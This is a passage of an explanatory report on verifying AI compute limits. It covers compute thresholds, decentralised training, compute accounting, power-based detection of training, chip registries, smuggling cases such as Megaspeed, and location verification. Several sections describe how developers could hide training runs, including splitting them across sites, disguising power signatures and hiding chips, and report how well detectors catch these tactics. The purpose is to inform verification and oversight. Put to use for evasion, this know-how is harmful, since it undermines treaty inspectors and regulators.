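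Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from autumn 2024, objects that customer checks usually have a compute threshold too, so an evader knows how small to make each part. California's vetoed SB 1047, for instance, would have required checks only when a customer rented enough compute to train a model that the bill covered. Shared running totals would answer much of this objection, but they would require competitors to exchange customer information, which privacy laws may restrict. They would also miss any developer who owns the chips.

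### Rahman's ranking of countermeasures

Rahman rated six countermeasures aimed at developers with their own hardware by how well they would work against private groups and governments, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
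| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, since nobody has tried the measures on a real hidden network. The high rating for bandwidth limits depends on governments being able to enforce them, which Rahman doubts. A limit low enough to hinder such a network would also slow ordinary households' internet connections, and there are too many internet customers to check them all.

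Monitoring internet traffic is not a reliable way to detect training spread across many sites. Most traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data moves and where it goes. Low-communication training can exchange so little data that it is hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

A chip registry, which records who holds each chip and may also check where it is, works better against split training because it doesn't depend on finding the connection between sites. A split run is less efficient than an ordinary one, so its developer needs more chips in total and has to keep more of them off the registry. The registry's main weakness is older hardware, much of which can't report its location.

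Registration by memory limits how large a model each unregistered site can hold. The draft treaty originally counted only a cluster's speed, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the limit and still hold a fairly large model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the addition of a 1,280-gigabyte memory limit to the treaty. Ordinary research workstations and standard AI servers have much less memory than this.

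MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper also gives about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, but puts the extra cost at only about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, because somebody has to equip and maintain each one.

### Whether compute thresholds can last

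Some critics conclude that compute thresholds will fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It also cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would therefore require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

Hyperdimensional adds that a legislature cannot easily correct a threshold after setting it. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies unless the legislature raises it. But developers also learn to reach the same capabilities with less compute, so raising the threshold exempts increasingly capable models. The EU already faces this choice. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, and the AI Act allows updates but has no formula for them. If the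 compute required for a given capability falls tenfold a year, developers could train a model with that capability below the higher threshold a year earlier than below the present one.

The newsletter still described thresholds as good enough to get the roughly four largest AI companies talking to the government. It warned that stricter control could drive AI development out of sight, much as the war on drugs did to the drug trade.

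Defenders of compute governance reply that splitting a large training run across sites does not make it small. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute, but not how much they need. The largest companies can adopt the same methods and will probably stay ahead. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as one in a single data centre. The developer has to buy more chips and hire more people to maintain them, which leaves more purchases for investigators to trace and more employees who might reveal the project. Using more hardware lets the developer finish sooner but makes the operation easier to notice.

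This reply is fairly convincing for runs near California's threshold, which would take thousands of sites and billions of dollars of hardware. It is weaker near the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, where a run needs few people and far less hardware.

It also doesn't address the argument from efficiency. A developer who waits for better methods needs fewer chips and fewer people, and so becomes harder to detect. For this reason, the draft treaty restricts research as well as compute. Rahman assumes that under such a treaty algorithms would improve by only 50% a year, in which case a tenfold reduction in the compute needed would take 5.7 years. The EU's and California's laws don't restrict research. To keep covering the same capabilities, their regulators would have to either lower the thresholds repeatedly, which would mean supervising many more developers, or test what models below the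 thresholds can do.

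## Undeclared training inside declared data centres

A developer with a large data centre can carry out a secret training run in a building that inspectors already know about, among thousands of chips doing other work, so it may not need a hidden site. The developer might report a smaller run than the real one, record training as inference (running a finished model to answer requests), or use spare capacity to train a second model that appears in no record.

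### Compute accounting

The basic check is compute accounting, in which inspectors compare the work that the chips did with the work that the owner declared:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = declared workloads + explained remainder

The remainder covers work that produced nothing to report, such as hardware tests and runs that crashed. If the two sides don't match, a hidden run could explain the difference.

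Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s that runs at 40% of rated speed for 30 days:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

An unexplained 1% of this would be 10^24 FLOP a month, as much as 1,000 of the chips can do. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs that reach 10^24 FLOP in total. In about six months, the unexplained 1% would be enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples.

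The table shows the share of the cluster's work that a hidden run would take up. Inspectors can rule out the run only if the share of work they cannot account for is smaller than this.

| Size of hidden run | Where the figure comes from | Share of one month's work | Share of one year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California's threshold | 98% | 8% |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU threshold | 10% | 0.8% |
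| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty, new training | 1% | 0.08% |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty, further training | 0.1% | 0.008% |

A developer can spread a training run over a year, so the last column is the safer guide. No owner records utilisation that precisely. If inspectors estimate utilisation at 40% when it was 41%, they miss 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month.

Inspectors and owners also have to agree on what to count. Developers often repeat calculations to save memory. Repeating the whole prediction step adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the 70-billion-parameter model's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would become 8.4 × 10^24 operations on the chips. An owner who falsely claimed to have repeated this work would have 2.1 × 10^24 operations left for undeclared training. Baker and colleagues list duplicated operations among the problems compute accounting has to solve.

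### Logs and power readings

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud companies' billing records as usable today. These records are good evidence about a company's customers but weak evidence about the company itself, because the company keeps them.

A power meter outside the owner's control gives inspectors an independent figure, because every operation takes energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the meter records only the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation this uncertainty allows. In simplified form:

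hidden operations ≤ (D × (e_high − e_low) + u) / e_hidden

D is the number of declared operations, and e_high and e_low are the most and least energy that each could plausibly have taken. e_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take, and u is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. Suppose a declared operation takes 8 to 10 units of energy, a hidden one takes at least 5, and the overheads are known exactly. Then 100 declared operations could conceal up to 40 hidden ones.

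The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues applied both limits using measurements from Nvidia A100s, the chips that preceded the H100, and found that a power reading might not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It is deliberately pessimistic, since it combines worst cases that might not occur together, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could still hide at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included rerunning the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

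If 5.9% also held for the cluster of 100,000 H100s, a developer could hide 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month. The hidden total would exceed the EU's threshold in the first month and California's within seven months. Energy totals are therefore far too imprecise to enforce the draft treaty's limits.

### Recognising training

Power readings are more useful for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. Training alternates between heavy calculation, weight updates and, on a large cluster, pauses while the chips exchange results. The chip's power draw therefore rises and falls in a regular cycle, about once a second. Inference does not update the weights and usually has no such cycle.

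Researchers have tried to detect this pattern inside the chip, at its power cable and at the building's power supply. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models, but wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. At that rate, a single round of checks on 100,000 chips running only inference would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them.

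They then spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. It detected most new kinds of disguise more than 90% of the time. The hardest ones were designed by an attacker who knew how the classifier worked, and it detected these only 43 to 87% of the time unless it had already been trained on them. It detected disguised runs across several chips at least 99.6% of the time, which is encouraging because large runs need many chips. But the owner's software reports these readings and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs tamper-resistant hardware.

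Inspectors can avoid this problem by clamping their own current probe to the chip's power cable, but they need physical access to every server they monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this method on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for language models new to the classifier. It detected training under three of four unfamiliar disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixed small weight updates with a lot of inference, only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the update itself raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

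A meter on the building's supply would be far easier to install. In a simulation, Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). The best disguise they tried hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but after a full day the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard.

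However, the simulation only tested for runs that made up at least 20% of the site's load, and it treated several smaller training runs as normal background. A hidden run that used 1% of a data centre could therefore go unnoticed. No one has yet tried the method on measurements from a real multi-chip facility, and some legitimate inference has a regular cycle that could cause false alarms.

### Recognising declared work

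Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach. The inspector records the chip's current while the chip does the owner's declared work, and later flags any current that looks different. This needs no examples of training, so a new disguise isn't enough to escape detection unless it makes the hidden work resemble the declared work very closely.

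In a test on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a second automatic check. The chip was busy for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the false alarm rate for busy chips is uncertain. The model had only 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not designed to defeat this monitor.

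The method also depends on clean reference recordings. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It then raises no alarm on either declared work or hidden training, so the absence of an alarm does not prove compliance. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control the recordings, make them over several sessions, and later test the monitor by running known training. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a mistake or a harmless scientific program. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation.

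### Recomputing samples of declared work

Inspectors can also check that declared training took place as the owner described. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps records that let someone else repeat selected parts of a run. A check could work as follows:

1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and the order of the training data.
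2. It gives inspectors a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random.
4. The developer loads those files into a secure cluster, which checks the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved weights.

If the developer divided the 70-billion-parameter model's run into 1,000 intervals, repeating ten of them would take 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the original compute. Repeating them would also show how long the declared work should have taken, which would make it harder for the developer to hide another run by exaggerating the size of the declared one.

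Replaying a training run exactly is difficult because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. *OVIG* notes that software built for speed rarely gives identical results each time. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which leaves some room for false records. According to Baker and colleagues, how to test for records designed to pass a partial check is an open research problem. Cryptographic proofs could replace these replays, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

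Both sides must also trust the secure cluster, because the developer's most valuable secrets pass through it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Recomputation also can't check work that the owner didn't record.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Inspectors can put taps between chips, to check that the traffic matches the declared work, or on every cable that leaves the cluster.

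Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) chose the second option in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their taps would hash everything that enters or leaves the cluster, and inspectors would receive only the hashes. If inspectors later asked about a particular hash, the owner would have to submit the original data to a secure facility that checks it without revealing it. A gateway would also block less obvious ways of sending information, such as the timing of signals. The design uses passive optical parts so that neither country has to rely on a processor made by the other. In June 2026 this was still a proposal, though the team estimated that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

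These taps are meant to stop the owner from secretly taking the results of a hidden training run out of the cluster, which makes such a run less useful. They don't detect training inside the cluster.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a simpler restriction, in which inspectors divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could still carry text answers, which are small, but would delay the much larger updates sent during training. If a group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it needs a connection of 400 kilobytes a second. At that speed, sending one full update for the 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take four days. Even with the low-communication methods that reduce traffic 500-fold, sending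 updates would take an average of about 12 minutes per training step.

The restriction would prevent groups from combining, but a single group could still train a model. At 40% of rated speed, 128 H100s perform 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP a month. One month of training would exceed the draft treaty's limit on further training, and the total would reach the limit on new training in less than eight months.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

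Secure hardware could produce the most complete record. Some Nvidia chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which could let two parties run only code that both have approved, without either seeing the other's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate security processor for each AI chip. The processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random weights at the start of training and add up the total compute behind a finished model. The receipts must also record where each part of the total came from, because if two results build on the same earlier one, adding their receipts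 would count the earlier work twice.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototype of this kind of metering as of April 2026. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. The paper gives one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. Devices added to existing chips could be ready sooner, but each side would still have to trust that nobody had built a secret weakness into the hardware.

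| Method | What it can show | What it requires | Whom or what inspectors must trust | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and bills | Declared users, chips and hours | Nothing new | The company keeping the records | In use |
| Energy totals | A loose limit on hidden work | A power meter | The meter | Meters exist, but the limit is too loose |
| Chip readings | Whether work looks like training | Protected reporting on each chip | The chip's hardware and software | Tested on real chips |
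| External power patterns | Training, or any undeclared work | Probes on servers or a meter on the building | The sensors and reference recordings | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Recomputation | Whether a declared run is genuine | Saved records and a secure cluster | The cluster, which the owner must also trust | Research |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or leaving the site | Taps on every relevant cable | The installation and physical security | Design |
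| Secure hardware | Which code ran and how much compute it used | New chips or added devices | The maker and the supply chain | Some features on sale, metering years away |

### When training consists mostly of inference

Several of these methods depend on training and inference looking different. Reinforcement learning makes them more alike, because generating the model's attempts at each problem is inference. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one of them. Generating all ten takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token position, and training on the one takes six. More than three-quarters of the computation is therefore ordinary inference, though all of it serves to train the model.

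Inference can also look like training. Reading a long prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units much busier than writing an answer does. When Kimpson applied one of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to recordings of a chip reading prompts, the classifier labelled every recording as training. A classifier with a single label for inference is therefore likely to become less useful, and inspectors will need declarations of which model ran and for what purpose.

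Even a correct label may not be enough if the data leaves the site. A declared data centre could generate millions of attempts that look like answers to customers, while an unmonitored cluster elsewhere uses them to update a copy of the model. Inspectors at the declared site would find only inference. Twenty billion tokens take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so taps on outgoing cables would help only if guards also controlled what people carried out of the building.

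### Military and commercial secrecy

Owners have good reasons to resist close inspection. A network tap or secure cluster that handles a company's weights could help a rival steal them, and a government would worry even more about military models. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the data with technology that keeps it confidential. External power probes are also attractive because they don't read the model or its data.

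*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, assumes that the two sides are hostile governments with the best hackers in the world. Under its proposal, confidential data would never leave the owner's site, even encrypted. A sealed system inside the site would check the data and report only facts that both sides had agreed in advance to disclose. The goal is to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

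A government might demand an exemption for military computing, which would leave a large gap in an agreement with low limits. An exempt hall with 1,000 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP a month, as much as the unexplained 1% of the larger cluster.

### Totals or detailed checks

Researchers disagree about how detailed an agreement's monitoring needs to be. Kimpson and colleagues conclude from their simulations that a modest power meter is enough to make hidden training detectable and expensive. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that high-level figures, such as a model's total training compute or the split between training and inference, cannot expose a determined cheater. It calls for evidence that uniquely identifies every piece of AI work.

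Part of the disagreement is about what the rules would forbid. The draft concerns an agreement that bans certain uses of AI, and the hardest violation it considers is running an approved model for a banned purpose, which no compute total could reveal. An agreement that only limits the size of training runs needs less information. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, inspectors of the example cluster have to account for a little over 92% of a year's work, which a combination of logs, probes and recomputation might achieve. At 10^24 FLOP they have to account for more than 99.9%, and none of the published results comes close to that. A treaty with a low limit would therefore need detailed checks even if it regulated only training compute.

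### How random sampling changes the odds

Detailed checks don't require inspectors to examine everything. If a fraction f of the records conceals forbidden work, and inspectors check n records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of detection, whether the data centre has 100,000 records or 100 million. Inspectors could also check 50 a month. The cheater would then have a 61% chance of going undetected for the first month, but only about a 5% chance of going undetected for six.

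Small violations are harder to find. If only 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors who check 300 have a 26% chance of finding a false one, and they need to check about 3,000 to reach 95%. For the example cluster, 0.1% of a month's computation is 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on further training.

A cheater who wants to remain in an agreement has to avoid being caught even once. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses a rule from research on computer security, in which cheating is not worthwhile if:

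chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a government would lose 20 times as much from being caught as it could gain from secret training, a detection chance above 5% should deter it. This assumes that the government makes the same calculation. One that believed a secret model would give it a decisive advantage might accept a much higher chance of being caught.

The formula also assumes that hidden work leaves a record that inspectors might pick, and that they recognise a violation when they examine that record. If a second model's training never enters the records, checking more records won't reveal it. Inspectors therefore have to capture all the activity, with taps or secure hardware, before they can rely on samples.

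Genuine records can also fail the check because of faulty memory or a software bug. If 1% do, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms. A cheater could blame a real violation on the same kinds of fault. The draft therefore recommends that both sides study the common errors before an agreement starts and decide in advance how much more the owner must reveal after each unexplained failure.

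## Tracking chips and finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can check what a chip is computing only if they know where it is. An authority that wants to find undeclared chips can track every chip from the factory or search for the buildings that house them. The United States already tries to track some chips to enforce its export controls, and independent researchers study large data centres in satellite images. The results of both efforts give a rough idea of how much each approach misses.

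### From the factory to the rack

AI chips are made in fabrication plants, where machines print circuits on silicon wafers. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips, so an authority could count new chips there. After a chip leaves the plant, it passes through several companies, often in different countries, and each company keeps its own records.

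| Stage | What happens | Usual records | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A plant makes the processors | Production and test results | Output from an undeclared plant |
| Packaging | A factory joins each processor to its memory | Units received, finished and rejected | Working chips written off as faulty |
| Server assembly | A manufacturer installs the chips in servers | Serial numbers and the buyer's name | A buyer that is only a front |
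| Export | The servers cross a border | Export licences and customs declarations | A later shipment to another country |
| Resale | An owner sells used or surplus chips | Invoices, if the parties keep them | Private sales |
| Installation | A data centre puts the servers in racks | Inventories and reports from the servers' software | Chips that leave after the count |

A chip registry would bring these records together, provided that someone updated it after every sale. The regulator could then reconcile each owner's inventory:

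missing chips = received − sold − scrapped − counted

If a cloud company received 10,000 chips, sold 1,500 and scrapped 200, inspectors should find 8,300. If they count 8,100, 200 are missing. The company may have a harmless explanation, such as servers in transit or under repair, so inspectors should ask for the serial numbers and look at those chips in person. Checking serial numbers also prevents an owner from presenting the same chips at two sites.

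A regulator can detect false entries by comparing records from different companies. If a server maker reports shipping 10,000 chips and its customer reports receiving 9,000, the regulator knows which shipment to investigate. The comparison fails if both companies agree to report the same false figure.

Chips sold before the registry began are the hardest to account for, because the regulator has no reliable initial count. Millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, and they knew of no central record of them. A regulator would have to rely on owners' declarations, old sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. An owner who wanted to hide chips could leave them out of the declaration, and the original seller might not know about later resales. If a country had five million chips when its registry opened and the regulator could not locate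 1% of them, 50,000 chips would be missing. That is more than 3,000 times the number that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow in an unregistered cluster.

### How many chips reach China illegally

The best evidence on how many chips go missing comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely.

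Epoch AI made two estimates with the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how widely the results vary. One estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legitimate supply chain in 2024 and 2025. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. In simplified form, the calculation is:

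total smuggled = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

For the other estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal, by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, they assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers.

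| Estimate | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From alleged diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The bottom of the combined range is higher than the bottom of either original range because the combination averages random draws from the two estimates, and a very low draw from one rarely coincides with a very low draw from the other. The narrower combined range is justified only to the extent that the two estimates have independent errors. Both rely partly on the same kind of investigative journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

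### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The employees allegedly sold servers containing the chips to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

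The indictment states that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that brokers sent most of the company's orders there, because the company could not have stored or used so many servers itself. Epoch AI therefore assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth was diverted there. A regulator with a registry could have compared the company's purchases with the size of its data centres and noticed that it was buying more servers than it could use.

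The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Reporting quoted by Epoch AI says that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025 and that Nvidia's inspections had found about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 missing. *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that Nvidia had visited 12 sites and declared that everything was where it should be. When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia said it had since checked other warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it would not say how many chips it had found.

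The missing chips may therefore never have left Megaspeed, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. But Nvidia has not explained why two of the eight data centre operators it said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says an investigation in Singapore ended without action against it.

A supplier's sales ban also did not keep new chips from reaching Megaspeed. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia says it banned sales to the company in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send parts and replacements since the ban.

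In this case the seller counted its own customer's chips, although it had a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. Journalists found the gap by comparing the count with customs records. Government investigators were slower. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, needed a senior official's approval before contacting Nvidia. The bureau paused its work on the case in late 2025 at the Justice Department's request. It says it follows proper procedure in all enforcement. The two departments have since confirmed a criminal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, and have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations so far.

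### What the known cases leave out

Investigators have detected an unknown share of chip smuggling. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Its range ran from 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If half of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 1.4 million at a detection rate of 10%, 564,000 at 25%, and 176,000 at 80%. More cases alone would not settle the matter, because a new indictment could mean that smuggling has grown or that investigators have got better at finding it.

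The known cases also overrepresent large, repeated schemes, because catching one regular smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments. Epoch AI's list does include a student with six chips, but journalists found dozens of small dealers whose total sales nobody has counted. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled. Confirming that chips stay in place requires continued monitoring, because a single visit only shows where they are that day.

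Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure as the starting point for its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, and Epoch AI based part of its resale model on the think tank's method.

All these figures describe commercial smuggling under export controls, with no registry and few inspections. A treaty with a registry and more inspections might lose fewer chips. However, a government hiding its own project could give smugglers state protection and false documents, which most commercial dealers do not have.

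### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip that can prove roughly where it is would let a regulator notice when someone moves it. The regulator's server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

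distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 30 milliseconds to get there and back. Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Using several servers narrows the area further. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

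The method works only if nobody can extract the chip's private key. Someone with the key could put another computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100s contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from the most capable governments. They estimate that new chips with stronger protection would take at least two years to develop.

A separate security processor, like the one proposed for metering, could confirm a chip's location from inside a tamper-proof case and be ready sooner. Developing it might take one or two years, and producing the devices and fitting them to existing chips might take about another year. But technicians would need access to each chip, so the regulator would first have to find the chips it was missing.

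The regulator also has to treat a missing response as a warning sign, since a chip without an internet connection cannot send one. Broken servers and power cuts also prevent responses, so inspectors would have to investigate many harmless cases. Even a correct location does not reveal who is using the chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

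### Licences that expire

A time-limited operating licence would make a missing chip stop working. A regulator would issue the licence as a signed digital message that names the chip and gives an expiry date or a maximum number of operations. The chip would check the signature and stop running, or slow down, once the licence expired. To renew the licence, the owner would have to show that the chip was still where it should be and that its use was permitted.

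Scher and Thiergart note that regulators might not need to locate chips that they could control through licences. Licences would also deal with chips that lose contact, because those chips would stop working when their licences expired. But the length of the licence matters, because a thousand stolen H100s with 30 days left on their licences could still reach the draft treaty's limit on new training.

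For this to work, the chip must have a clock or counter that its owner cannot reset and a licence check that nobody can remove. The regulator must also protect its signing key, since a thief could use it to issue licences for any chip. Governments might object even if the technology were secure, because whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres. A fault in the licensing system could also shut them down. An international agreement would therefore need rules on who may refuse a licence and what happens if the issuer fails.

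### Chip tracking in late 2026

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. The program can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older generation that includes the H100.

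The software uses signal delay and server data to judge whether chips are in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, close to the number Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement is useful, but smugglers have little reason to install software that reports their chips' location.

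The US Congress may soon make some kind of tracking compulsory. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

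In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed chip tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, its stronger security mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. A version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require basic mechanisms, two years to study stronger ones, and up to two more to require those. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also objects that the text allows periodic inspections without requiring them to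 be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them.

The quoted text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. A chip already installed abroad would therefore seem exempt until it moved again or changed hands. The committee's version would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without that record, the United States would have tracking devices but no complete registry.

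### Finding and measuring data centres

If chips are already unaccounted for, investigators can look for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find large AI data centres. They usually start with news reports, company announcements, social media posts and existing databases. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

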